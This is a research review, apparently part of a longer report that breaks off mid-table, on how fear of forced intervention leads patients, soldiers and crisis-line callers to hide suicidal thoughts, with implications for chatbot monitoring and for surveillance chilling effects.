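Chatbots that can alert a relative are new, but doctors and therapists have long been able to act on what a patient tells them, in serious cases by sending the patient to hospital against their will. Many patients hide suicidal thoughts from these professionals, though it is harder to establish how many do so because of what the professional might do. The evidence comes from patients, students and soldiers, so it can only suggest how chatbot users might behave.

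### How many patients keep quiet

Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation among Ideators*, reviewed 22 papers on people who deny suicidal thoughts. About half of those with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of the people who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before. Obegi concluded that a denial alone is not enough to judge someone's risk.

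Some of these denials may have been true. Julie Richards of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system, and her colleagues interviewed 26 people who had probably attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire. According to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits*, many said they had not been having such thoughts when they filled it in. Ten had been drinking when they attempted suicide, and several described unplanned attempts after heavy drinking. More trust in their doctor would not have changed the answers of people who had nothing to conceal. Other interviewees did hide their thoughts.

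Surveys that ask people directly about hiding avoid this problem, though they depend on memory and honesty. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, ran two online surveys of American adults, one with 2,011 respondents and the other with 2,499 aged 50 and over. Among people who had ever had suicidal thoughts, 37.8% in the first survey and 37.0% in the second said they had at some time avoided telling a clinician. The results are very close despite average ages of about 36 and 61, which is reassuring because neither sample was fully representative of the country. But the question covered a whole lifetime, so someone who said nothing to one doctor and told the next a week later would still count as having withheld.

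McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 191 people, or 39%, had never told the professional about the thoughts. Most of the 191 had told somebody else. Sixty-one participants said one reason was that the professional had never asked, which isn't concealment unless they also had another reason for keeping quiet. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the thoughts and the treatment had overlapped, so the 39% could include people who first had suicidal thoughts after they stopped seeing the professional.

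An earlier survey suggests that outright lying is common too. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) reports that 31% of 547 therapy clients admitted lying to their therapist about suicidal thoughts. The 547 included clients who had never had such thoughts, so the rate among those who had must be higher.

Averaging these figures would make little sense because Levy and colleagues counted people who had ever held back suicidal thoughts, McGillivray and colleagues counted people who had never told a particular professional about them, and Obegi looked at denials in interviews. But even the lowest figure would mean that therapists and doctors often don't hear about suicidal thoughts from patients they are already treating.

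### What patients say they fear

Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) provides the most direct evidence on motives. They recruited 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist and asked them to explain why in their own words. Seventy per cent wrote about unwanted practical effects outside therapy. The main one was involuntary hospitalisation, which clients expected even if they disclosed only mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment came second. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospital were reduced or controlled.

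Everyone in this sample had concealed something, so the 70% doesn't show how common concealment is or how much difference fear of hospital makes. Clients who told their therapists everything may have been just as afraid, in which case the fear would not explain why some people hid their thoughts and others didn't. The clients predicted that they would be more honest if the threat were reduced, but only a trial of assurances that reduce it could test that.

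*Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?* (Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues) cites the 70% as the share of clients who feared being hospitalized, but the figure covers a wider category, practical outcomes. In Blanchard's dissertation, which used a sample of 107 concealers that probably overlaps with the 66, that category also included unwanted medication, damage to a career or schooling, other people finding out, and harming or upsetting loved ones. If the later paper sorted its answers the same way, the 70% would include a client who kept quiet to avoid worrying their mother. Blanchard also warns that the dissertation's sample had too few men and members of minorities, and an unknown mix of mild and severe risk.

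McGillivray and colleagues also found that the most common reason for not telling a professional was fear of what would happen to the information, with 133 people concerned that the professional wouldn't keep it confidential. The paper reports this as 25.9% of all 513 participants. But according to its description of the questionnaire, only the 191 who had not told were asked why, and 133 is about 70% of them. Far fewer people, 74, chose fear of judgement or a poor response. This group's median age was 17, so many were probably thinking of their parents when they worried about confidentiality, and may not have had hospital in mind.

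Levy and colleagues found a different order of reasons. Embarrassment was the most common (72.7% in the first survey and 70.9% in the second), followed by not wanting a judgement or lecture (66.4% and 53.4%). The figures for not wanting to have to do something difficult afterwards, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist, were 62.4% and 51.1%. These percentages pool the reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse and sexual assault, so the figure for embarrassment can include someone who hid only a sexual assault.

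Pooling probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Are you having thoughts of suicide?* reports a similar result for suicidal thoughts alone. In that survey of 306 undergraduates who had considered suicide at some point, worries about stigma were the most common barrier to answering accurately.

Who was listening may explain some of the difference. Blanchard and Farber asked about therapists, while Levy and colleagues asked about any medical caregiver, including a nurse or a family doctor. People who have confided in a therapist for months may be less embarrassed, but the therapist can still send them to hospital. The undergraduates said they had answered most accurately when a mental health professional asked, which fits this idea.

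Blanchard notes that therapy clients' motives also vary with what they are hiding, and that shame has often ranked first when researchers asked about secrets in general. Admitting an affair, for example, is embarrassing, but it won't lead a therapist to have the client committed. The method may also affect the results, because ticking "embarrassed" on a list takes no effort, while people who write their own answer may mention only their main reason.

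Recent interviews and online posts show more specifically what consequences people fear. *I just held it to myself* (Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after birth. Most had feared that a professional would judge them unfit as mothers. One didn't want to be separated from her child, so she told her provider that she was doing great. In the earlier inequality, B > p × C, the harm of losing a child (C) is so large that even a very small chance of it (p) could outweigh the comfort of talking (B).

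Other people don't know how likely a professional is to act on what they disclose. For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) ran online focus groups with 30 young adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. One had started seeing a university counsellor but was hesitant to be honest because she was studying outside her home state and wasn't sure what the reporting laws were. McGillivray and colleagues note that psychologists in Australia, America and the UK are legally required to report a risk of suicide only if the danger is immediate and specific and reporting is the only way to avert it. Blanchard and Farber suspect that many clients overestimate the consequences of disclosure.

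Focus group participants also talked about not wanting to burden others. One had safe people in her life but didn't want them to feel obliged to watch her for signs. Some of the people Richards and her colleagues interviewed had also kept quiet to avoid worrying anyone, and others had feared stigma or losing their autonomy.

Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, tried to avoid interviewer influence by studying 98 popular TikTok videos found through searches such as "lying to my therapist". Of the 90 videos that gave a reason, 34.4% presented disclosure as leading to punishment, and 31.1% were about managing other people's feelings and impressions, for example by sparing parents or keeping up a cheerful front. Seventeen mentioned wanting to avoid hospital. Shame did not appear as a theme, but Roske and colleagues point out that people who feel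 very ashamed may be unlikely to post about it. Jokes about escaping the hospital may also attract more viewers than sad stories about embarrassment. The videos covered psychiatric symptoms in general, not just suicidal thoughts.

Across these studies, fear of consequences is the best-supported main reason that therapy clients hide suicidal thoughts in particular. When the listener is a family doctor or someone else they know less well, embarrassment and fear of judgement seem at least as important. Not wanting to burden people also comes up repeatedly, but it is hard to rank because some researchers count it as a feared consequence and others as a separate motive.

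The motives also overlap. A teenager who doesn't want her parents to find out may fear both their reaction and the appointment they will make for her.

### What happens when the consequences change

People don't always know why they kept quiet about suicidal thoughts, and some reasons are easier to admit than others. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing what people report under different conditions, if the conditions differ mainly in the consequences of disclosure. In practice, the conditions usually differ in other ways too.

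US soldiers returning from a deployment fill in a health form that becomes part of their medical record. In 2008, Colonel Christopher Warner and his colleagues asked soldiers from a brigade about to leave Iraq to also answer many of the same questions on an anonymous survey. Psychiatric News summarised their results, published in 2011, in *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*. Only 1.2% of soldiers reported suicidal thoughts on the routine form, compared with 4.7% on the anonymous one. The share who met the criteria for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder was 4.2% on the routine form and 12.1% on the anonymous one.

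Only 1,712 of the 2,500 soldiers invited took the anonymous survey, and soldiers with problems may have been more willing to take part, but this can't explain the whole gap. The 4.7% who reported suicidal thoughts in the survey were about 80 soldiers. Even if nobody else among the 3,502 soldiers routinely screened had such thoughts, those 80 would be 2.3% of the total, almost twice the rate on the routine form. If the anonymous answers were true, nearly half of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts, and possibly more, left them off the form with their name on it.

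It is less clear what the soldiers were avoiding, because anonymity removes every consequence at once. A soldier who ticked the box on the routine form might expect a referral, a note on their record and trouble with their career. Many also believed it would delay their return home, although Elspeth Cameron Ritchie, a former army psychiatrist, told Psychiatric News that this was never official policy. An anonymous form removes these risks, but it also spares people embarrassment, since nobody can connect the answer to them. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of shame and fear of intervention.

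*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) describes a study in which 789 members of the US National Guard completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to military mental health professionals on site, who would not see their answers to the other. On the measure that could lead to a referral, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the other. Because the same people completed both, the gap can't come from differences in who chose to take part. But the researchers did not vary the order of the measures, so some soldiers may have answered the second differently just because they had already faced a similar question.

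Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues made a similar comparison with 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York. Each patient met a clinician and then, up to two weeks later, a research assistant. Both asked about suicidal intent, meaning suicidal thoughts with some intention of acting on them. More patients disclosed intent only to the research assistant (10.4%) than only to the clinician (5.6%).

The two studies look harder to interpret once the people who were inconsistent in the other direction are included. The National Guard figures here are calculated from the published percentages.

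| Where people reported suicidal thoughts or intent | National Guard | New York outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the confidential measure, or only to the assistant | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Only on the measure linked to referral, or only to the clinician | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| In both places | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| In neither | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Fear of referral can't explain why 2.3% of the soldiers reported suicidal thoughts only where a referral could follow. Some may have wanted help, and others may have read the two measures differently or answered carelessly. If careless answers were equally common in both directions, they would account for 2.3 of the 5.8 points in the first row, leaving 3.5 points that could come from the difference in consequences or the order of the questions. Those 3.5 points represent a little over a third of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts on the confidential measure.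 This estimate is rough, but it is fairer than the 61.5% who denied such thoughts on the other measure.

The outpatients were even less consistent. Of the 141 who disclosed intent to the clinician or the assistant, only 16 told both. Forty-four of the 60 who told their clinician did not tell the assistant, even though the assistant had less power over their treatment. Differences between the two meetings probably explain much of this disagreement. Clinicians recorded whether the patient had indicated an intent to end their life "at some point", while assistants asked whether the patient had had some intention of acting on their thoughts. Some patients may have felt better or worse by the second meeting, or found it easier to talk about suicide after doing so in the first. The assistants were also under less time pressure and may have shown more empathy.

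The assistants could also prompt a response, and they told patients at the start of the assessment that they would inform the clinicians about anyone at high risk of imminent suicidal behaviour. More patients disclosed to them anyway. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues suggest that the patients saw the assistants as far removed from the treatment team and so felt less threatened. If so, people respond to how powerful a listener seems as well as to what the listener has said it will do. But the assistants warned every patient, so the study can't show how many more would have disclosed without the warning.

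### Phone reports that people later deny

Another kind of comparison may seem closer to the case of chatbots because it involves a machine. In ecological momentary assessment, researchers use a phone to ask people about their mood several times a day, and later interview them. In *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), Obegi told Psychiatric News about a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal ideation on an app denied it in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. He concluded that something in the way professionals ask discourages people from answering honestly.

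*Detecting suicidal thoughts* describes what may be the same study. Fifty-one adults with major depression answered questions on their phones six times a day for a week, and an interviewer then asked them about that week. Of those who had reported suicidal thoughts by phone, 58% told the interviewer they had had none. The phone asked about the present moment and the interviewer asked about the whole week, so some people may have forgotten a brief thought by the time of the interview, or no longer considered it worth mentioning. The difference may therefore not show that people tell a phone what they hide from a person.

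*Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* compared adolescents' phone reports of suicidal ideation with their later answers on a survey and in an interview. Of 48 adolescents who had reported some ideation by phone, 20 denied it on the survey and 17 denied it in the interview. If people hid ideation mainly because an interviewer was present, denials should have been more common in the interview. Those who denied ideation in the interview had reported by phone that they wanted to die on an average of 2.6 occasions, compared with 14.1 for those who acknowledged it. This suggests that forgetting, or treating a rare thought as not worth counting, explains a good part of the gap between the phone reports and the later answers.

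The gap can also appear when there is no interviewer. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of research using this method, cites a study in which 69% of participants reported notably more suicidal ideation on their phones than on a questionnaire about the past.

Reporting suicidal thoughts on a phone can also have consequences. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* notes that many studies using such reports have safety procedures for participants who report rising risk, ranging from a reminder about sources of help to a full risk assessment. Researchers worry that participants learn what triggers these procedures and start to deny or play down their thoughts, but little is known about how often this happens. Comparing phone reports with and without a safety call would address the question about chatbots much more directly than comparing phone reports with interviews.

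People sometimes tell a professional who can act about suicidal thoughts they denied on a form. Blanchard cites a study of 355 clients at a college counselling centre, in which 13.8% denied suicidal ideation on the intake questionnaire but admitted it when a counsellor did a full suicide assessment. Unlike the questionnaire, the counsellor could intervene, but could also ask follow-up questions. One of the mothers Kobylski and colleagues interviewed found it easy to lie when her doctor asked only whether she was feeling okay, but she thought more specific questions would have revealed her problems earlier.

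### Whether those in most danger hide more

Concealment matters more when it causes a monitor to miss people who are about to attempt suicide than when it hides brief, mild suicidal thoughts.

McGillivray and colleagues found that the young people who had told their therapist about their suicidal thoughts were, on average, in more danger than those who had not. Of those who had told, 58.9% had attempted suicide at some time, compared with 28.3% of those who had not. Their suicidal thoughts were also somewhat more severe, scoring 13.9 against 10.4 on a 50-point scale. People may speak up when they get worse, which would be good news for anyone who relies on disclosure. But an attempt often reveals suicidal thoughts whether or not the person wants that, and it may be why they started therapy. After the researchers adjusted for past attempts and other factors, severity no longer clearly predicted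 who had told.

Other studies are less reassuring. The New York outpatients who disclosed suicidal intent only to the research assistant were more depressed and anxious than those who disclosed it only to their clinician. In *Detecting suicidal thoughts*, the adults who reported suicidal thoughts by phone but denied them to an interviewer were no less likely than the others to have a history of suicidal behaviour. The adolescents who denied their suicidal thoughts had had them less often, but a person can be in danger without thinking about suicide every day.

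People who disclose suicidal thoughts may still hide how serious the risk is. One mother interviewed by Kobylski and colleagues told her therapist that she had suicidal thoughts, but not that she had a plan and was close to acting on it. She wanted to talk to her therapist without saying so much that she would end up in hospital. She would have counted as disclosing in a survey that measured only whether people had told their therapist about suicidal thoughts.

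## What do callers hold back from crisis lines that can send the police?

On many American crisis lines, the person who answers can ask the emergency services to find the caller, and the people who arrive are often police officers. Callers who know this can avoid it by leaving out how bad things are, or by not calling at all. Otherwise, it should be easier to be honest on a crisis line than in therapy, because callers can withhold their name, hang up at any moment and never call again, while clients usually have to face the same therapist the next week.

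### How 988 judges danger

The largest American line is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which the federal government launched in July 2022. It connects people who call, text or chat to more than 200 local crisis centres. Counsellors have to ask everyone some version of two questions quoted in *The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024). The first is whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days, and the second is whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. If the person says yes to either, the counsellor does a longer assessment of their desire to die, their intent (a plan they have begun to act on), their capability (which includes past attempts and intoxication) and their "buffers" (anything in their life that could support them). The counsellor then decides whether the person is at "imminent risk".

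That decision doesn't automatically bring the police. According to 988 Lifeline's 2024 statement on its use of the police, counsellors should contact emergency services only if harm is imminent or under way and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan with the person. Such a plan might involve a relative, a trip to an emergency department, or a visit from a mobile crisis team, usually mental health workers who travel to the person. Since 2024, centres have had to look for these alternatives before calling 911. If the counsellor and the person cannot agree on a plan, the counsellor must act even without consent, an obligation centres accept when they join the network.

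Regular callers learn how operators respond to particular answers. One person interviewed by Leigh and colleagues always starts by saying "No, I'm not a danger to myself or others", even when actively suicidal, so that nobody calls the police. The same caller then has to convey the "right amount" of danger, because an operator who hears too little might hang up or treat the call as a low priority. Another interviewee didn't mention self-harm, expecting the operator to take it as a sign of suicidal intent. This is strategic classification, in which people change their answers because they know how those answers will be used. The study's 26 interviews can show how some callers do this, but they are too few to estimate how common it is.

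### A line that promises not to call

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line whose operators are all transgender, has nearly the opposite rule. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists three situations in which operators will call the authorities: the caller asks them to, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child-abuse law requires it. They will not call solely because the caller is in danger. OpenAI's stated policy on police referrals is similar.

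One of the most common questions Trans Lifeline's operators hear is "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" The organisation reports that countless callers would not have felt comfortable discussing even a dog walk without an assurance that the answer was no. Once reassured, many went on to share more difficult thoughts. Trans Lifeline also argues that forced interventions can increase callers' risk of suicide by making their lives worse. For example, a police visit can reveal a young person's gender identity to their family, and an ambulance bill can cause a poor caller to lose their home.

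This account rests mainly on the operators' experience. Trans Lifeline also surveyed about 800 trans people in 2015. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe calling one while in crisis. But the organisation gives no figures on how much callers disclose before and after the assurance. Callers may also open up because the person listening is trans, which would help even if the line had 988's rules.

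### The survey about being traced

Leigh and colleagues asked about disclosure more directly. In 2022 and 2023 they collected 210 valid responses from adults who had been through a crisis, suicidality or serious distress in the previous five years. They asked the 86 who had received help from a hotline whether, if 911 could trace their location and send responders, they would feel comfortable telling a hotline how suicidal or distressed they were. Fifty-four (62.8%) said no, 24 (27.9%) said yes and 8 (9.3%) were unsure.

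The 62.8% is not the share who would conceal their risk, because a person can feel uncomfortable saying something and still say it. The question was also hypothetical. Of the same 86 people, 55 had found the hotline helpful and 47 said they would definitely or probably use one again, although some of those 47 may have planned to be more careful about what they said.

The sample was far from typical of people who call crisis lines. Trans Lifeline helped fund the research and published the report, which calls for an end to non-consensual intervention. The researchers first recruited through email, texts and social media, offering a $40 gift card. After finding that 58% of the first responses were fraudulent, they circulated the survey only among people they knew and those people's contacts. Just over half of the final 210 respondents were trans, which had a large effect on the result. Among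 the 54 trans respondents who had received help from a hotline, 41 (76%) said they would not feel comfortable, compared with 13 (41%) of the 32 other respondents who had received such help. A sample with fewer trans people would probably have produced a lower figure, though 32 people are too few to say how much lower.

Seventeen of the 86 respondents had already experienced an emergency response during a hotline call. Eleven said they had consented to it, five said they had not, and one was unsure. Twelve of the 17 called the response harmful and 11 called it helpful, so at least six called it both.

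The researchers also asked why people would stay away. Of the 75 respondents who said they were unlikely to contact a hotline in future, 66 (88%) did not want to deal with emergency responders and 60 (80%) did not want to be hospitalised. Only 26 (35%) said they did not want to share personal difficulties with a stranger. Fear of consequences seemed much more important than embarrassment here, whereas the two were close in the studies of patients, but the choice of answers may explain some of that difference. Apart from "other", the list offered only four reasons, of which three concerned emergency responders, hospital or tracing, and none mentioned shame.

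A more representative survey gives less reason to think that fear keeps people away. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,531 Californian adults from a randomly recruited panel. After reading a short description of 988, 71.5% said they would be somewhat or very likely to contact it if they or someone they knew were in crisis. Among LGBT+ respondents, 77.2% said so, though they answered in November 2024, before the Trump administration ended 988's specialised service for LGBT+ callers.

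Aubel and colleagues asked 250 of the Californians how much each of ten factors would matter to their decision. Speaking to a counsellor immediately ranked highest, with 79.0% calling it very important. An assurance that the person in crisis would not be forced to go to hospital ranked near the bottom, with 18.4% calling it not at all important, but about four in five thought it mattered at least somewhat. Respondents may have been picturing a friend in crisis, and people may accept an ambulance for a friend that they would not want for themselves. The researchers didn't measure whether any respondents were suicidal, so the results can't show how the people most likely to face an intervention feel about it.

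### How often responders come

The 988 Lifeline says that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. Crisis Text Line, a separate service, has reported that fewer than 1% of its conversations lead to a police or ambulance response. Neither figure separates people who wanted help sent from people who didn't.

The Trevor Project, which supports young LGBTQ+ people and is affiliated with 988, gave Leigh and colleagues more detail.

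| Trevor Project calls | 2020 | 2021 | January to October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 53,292 | 84,257 | 127,599 |
| Classified as imminent risk | 548 | 1,219 | 1,427 |
| Involved emergency responders | 65 | 143 | 316 |
| Of these, without the caller's knowledge or consent | 35 | 83 | 152 |

About 0.12% of calls involved emergency responders in 2020, and about 0.25% did in 2022. Over the whole period, the caller had not agreed to their involvement or did not know about it in just over half of these cases.

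Leigh and colleagues think 988's figure of less than 2% is much too low. They cite a 2022 study by NRI, an organisation that analyses data on public mental health systems, in which states reported that crisis lines sent the police on an average of 3.6% of calls and mobile crisis teams on 16.9%. These averages are weak evidence that 988's figure is too low, because they include lines outside the 988 network, some callers may have welcomed a mobile crisis team, and a few states with very high rates pull the averages up. The median state sent the police on 2.0% of calls, and the highest on 17.3%. This variation is more worrying than the average, because callers can't easily tell whether the centre that answers is one that often sends the police.

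988 received over 10 million calls, texts and chats in its first two years, and it says that less than 2% involve emergency services. A rate of 2% would be 200,000 cases. Leigh and colleagues present that number as a minimum, but on 988's own figures it is a maximum, and it includes people who asked for an ambulance.

### Why a rare outcome can still deter

The published rates divide interventions by all calls, including those from people who are lonely or anxious but in no danger. A person deciding whether to describe a suicide plan needs to know the rate for callers who describe one. The Trevor Project involved responders without the caller's agreement or knowledge in 270 of 265,148 calls, or about one in 980. If all 270 were among the 3,194 calls that counsellors classified as imminent risk, the rate for those calls was about one in 12.

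This makes a large difference in the earlier inequality, B > p × C. With the same invented values, a benefit of 10 and a harm of 200, a chance of one in 980 gives an expected loss of about 0.2. A chance of one in 12 gives a loss of about 17, which exceeds the benefit and is enough to keep the person quiet. So someone who correctly understands the statistics could still decide to hide a plan. But many callers probably overestimate the danger. Even among the imminent-risk calls, about five in six ended without emergency responders, and a caller who mentions suicidal thoughts but has no plan presumably faces much lower odds.

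The risk also adds up for people who call often. If each conversation carried a 1% chance of an emergency response, someone who had ten conversations would have almost a 10% chance of at least one response. Sixty-three of the 86 hotline users in the survey had contacted a hotline at least twice in five years, which may partly explain why so many of them had experienced an emergency response.

People also hear about the cases that went badly. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 39 people in Oregon, aged 18 to 25, who had ever had suicidal thoughts. Kim, who had texted a crisis line, was nervous about ending up in hospital because she had seen it happen to people online. When 988 launched, people in Oliver's circle warned that it would call the police straight away. He looked into it and concluded that they were wrong,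 but the fear stayed in the back of his mind. If Oliver's experience is common, publishing accurate rates will help less than the inequality suggests.

Accurate rates of emergency intervention are also hard to find. In July 2022, Leigh and colleagues filed a freedom of information request with the federal agency that oversees 988, asking how many contacts had led to one. The agency replied two years later with a partial answer that included nothing about interventions. Callers who can't look up the odds are likely to give more weight to stories from friends.

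### What anonymity makes possible

Texting gives people more control over what they reveal. The young adults in the Oregon interviews liked having time to think and edit their messages before sending them. LaForge and colleagues found signs that some used this control to adjust how much suicidal thinking they disclosed, to get the support they wanted without bringing the police or an ambulance. A counsellor can't tell from a calm message whether the person is calm or has edited out signs of distress.

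Belief in anonymity also brought people to the service. Jazz felt more comfortable believing that the counsellor couldn't contact anyone he knew or find out where he lived. He may have been wrong, since crisis text conversations occasionally end with responders at someone's address. If so, a plain warning might have made him less open, but without one, the service would have been relying on his mistake. Others doubted that they would be anonymous. Renee, who had never texted a crisis line, feared that the conversation would go on some sort of record, and Jamie worried about a future employer finding out.

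Many participants were hiding from people they knew. Charlie was afraid that his mother or school would find out he was suicidal, and Paul texted because his parents would have heard him on the phone. A promise never to send the police would have done little for either of them if the line could still call their parents.

The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, because LaForge and colleagues used a convenience sample. Of the 39 participants, 85% belonged to a sexual minority, and 13 had never texted a crisis line. The study also had its own escalation rule, which the interviewer explained before each interview. She would stop and connect the participant to 988 if they revealed severe suicidal thoughts. No one said anything that required this. Perhaps nobody was in that much danger, but some participants may have held back because they knew what would happen if they said they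 were.

Confidentiality can matter a great deal to callers even when an uninvited response isn't their main fear. Hine, Wallace and Bates (2021), in *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men*, analysed data on 719 callers to a British helpline for male victims of domestic abuse. Of those who answered the question, 418 (65.1%) said they would not have called if the helpline had not been confidential. The researchers link this to the stigma of being a male victim. Call handlers suggested the police as a source of help to 391 of the men, so many were probably willing to consider involving the police if the decision was theirs.

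The 65.1% figure has weaknesses too. Call handlers asked the question at the end of the call, and only about half of all callers agreed to have their data collected. People are also poor judges of what they would have done under different rules. The promise also often prevents staff from acting to protect a caller they believe is in danger. Hine and colleagues note that call handlers have found this frustrating.

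### The case for acting without consent

In its statement, 988 Lifeline agrees with critics that involuntary interventions can cause trauma and shame, and can deter people from seeking help again. It defends the practice by arguing that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying, and that someone who contacts a suicide prevention line is probably still undecided. It adds that severe distress can stop a person from seeing alternatives, and that psychosis, alcohol or drugs can further impair their judgement. If this is right, someone who refuses help during a crisis may want it a day later.

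One caller interviewed by Leigh and colleagues, by contrast, lives with chronic suicidal thoughts that are not usually dangerous and calls hotlines to keep them that way. The caller gets frustrated when an operator hears the word "suicide" and treats the call as an emergency. Both descriptions probably fit some callers, and counsellors have to judge from what they hear which one applies.

Whether counsellors can do this reliably is in dispute. Leigh and colleagues cite an analysis of 50 years of research in which professional risk assessments predicted suicide no better than guessing. But predicting whether a person will eventually die by suicide is much harder than recognising that a caller has already started an attempt. The finding is therefore a better argument against sending responders because of a risk score than against sending them to a caller who is losing consciousness.

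Some evidence suggests that crisis lines help the people who use them. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies and found that phone and text counselling consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts in the short term. In one of these, Madelyn Gould and colleagues questioned 550 people who had received follow-up calls after contacting the predecessor of 988, and 79 per cent said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

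Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) are more cautious in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*. They judged 80% of the studies in their earlier review to be at high risk of bias. Many compared callers at the start and end of a call with no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Many also left out the callers at the highest risk, who are most likely to receive an intervention. This research therefore supports talking to suicidal people but provides little evidence about sending responders to them. Critics can also use it to argue that, if the conversation itself helps, people miss out on that help when fear keeps them from calling.

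The strongest evidence that some callers need more than conversation comes from a study in which researchers silently monitored 1,431 crisis calls. Hoffberg and colleagues recount that the researchers twice started an emergency rescue themselves because a caller was at imminent risk and the helper had not acted. Under an absolute ban on uninvited help, they would have had to keep listening. Fear may not explain every silence, since helpers in the same study did not ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of the calls.

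The dispute depends on how many deaths uninvited responses prevent and how many people the possibility of one keeps away, and both numbers are unknown. If one in 20 of the Trevor Project's 270 cases would otherwise have ended in death, and every response succeeded, the responses would have saved 13 or 14 lives. If one in a thousand ordinary calls prevents a death, deterring about 13,500 calls, or 5% of the number the line answered, would lead to as many deaths as the responses prevented. Both rates are invented, and the comparison leaves out people who call but conceal their danger, as well as those harmed by the response itself. Still, it shows that a fairly small deterrent effect could cancel out the benefit of a rare but life-saving intervention.

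None of these studies compares disclosure on lines that can send help without consent with disclosure on lines that can't. The most rigorous trial Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed tested a training course for counsellors, and callers were more likely to become less suicidal during calls with trained staff. A comparison of 988 with Trans Lifeline would be hard to interpret, because callers choose which to call and the lines differ in more than their rules on sending help. Randomly assigning suicidal callers to a line that won't send help without their consent would be very hard to justify.

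The effect of what callers are told would be easier to test. LaForge and colleagues recommend studying what happens when text services say more about what leads to escalation. A text service could adapt the randomised notice experiment proposed earlier for chatbots, with counsellors following the same rules for everyone.

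## Does being watched change what people say and look up elsewhere?

Callers to a crisis line know that someone is listening to them in particular, whereas chatbot monitoring is mostly automatic and covers everyone, so users may not feel that anybody is interested in them. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 chapter, Tucker and Alex Marthews disagree with the common argument that people hardly react to this kind of surveillance. According to that argument, a driver may panic at the sight of a police car by the road but give little thought to a program that collects everyone's data. Tucker and Marthews cite studies of what people searched for, read and said online after they learned about such a program.

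These studies test for chilling effects on lawful speech and searches. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, describes two accounts of what people fear. In the older one, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that they fear punishment and don't trust the courts to protect the innocent. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, added vaguer risks, such as being labelled a deviant or having private information leak. Solove's account better fits someone with suicidal thoughts, who has broken no law but may dread being labelled or found out.

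Chilling effects are hard to measure because nobody can count the searches people decided not to make. Researchers could ask people, but Penney notes that people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows. Researchers can instead compare behaviour before and after a surprising revelation about surveillance, or remind randomly chosen people that they are being watched and see whether they become more guarded.

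### Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

On 6 June 2013, The Guardian and The Washington Post began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The surveillance predated the leaks, but most people had not known about it. In a 2014 Pew survey cited by Penney, 87% of American adults said they had heard at least a little about the government collecting information on calls, emails and other online communications.

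Penney examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. He took terrorism keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching articles in English, on topics such as dirty bombs and car bombs. The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if the government were monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so not everyone was afraid to read about these topics.

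Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. But views might have been falling anyway. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the event + error

Here "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the jump or drop when it happens, and β₃ is the change in the trend. A lasting chilling effect should make both β₂ and β₃ negative.

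The estimated drop was 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. That estimate depended partly on the article about Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or about 24%. Views had been rising by 41,421 a month before the drop and fell by 26,092 a month afterward.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15% in June 2013, so some of this fall had nothing to do with terrorism. Subtracting the overall drop leaves a fall of roughly ten percentage points. Penney then compared 30 of the more privacy-sensitive terrorism articles with articles on related but less worrying subjects.

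| Group of articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | After correcting for similarity between neighbouring months |
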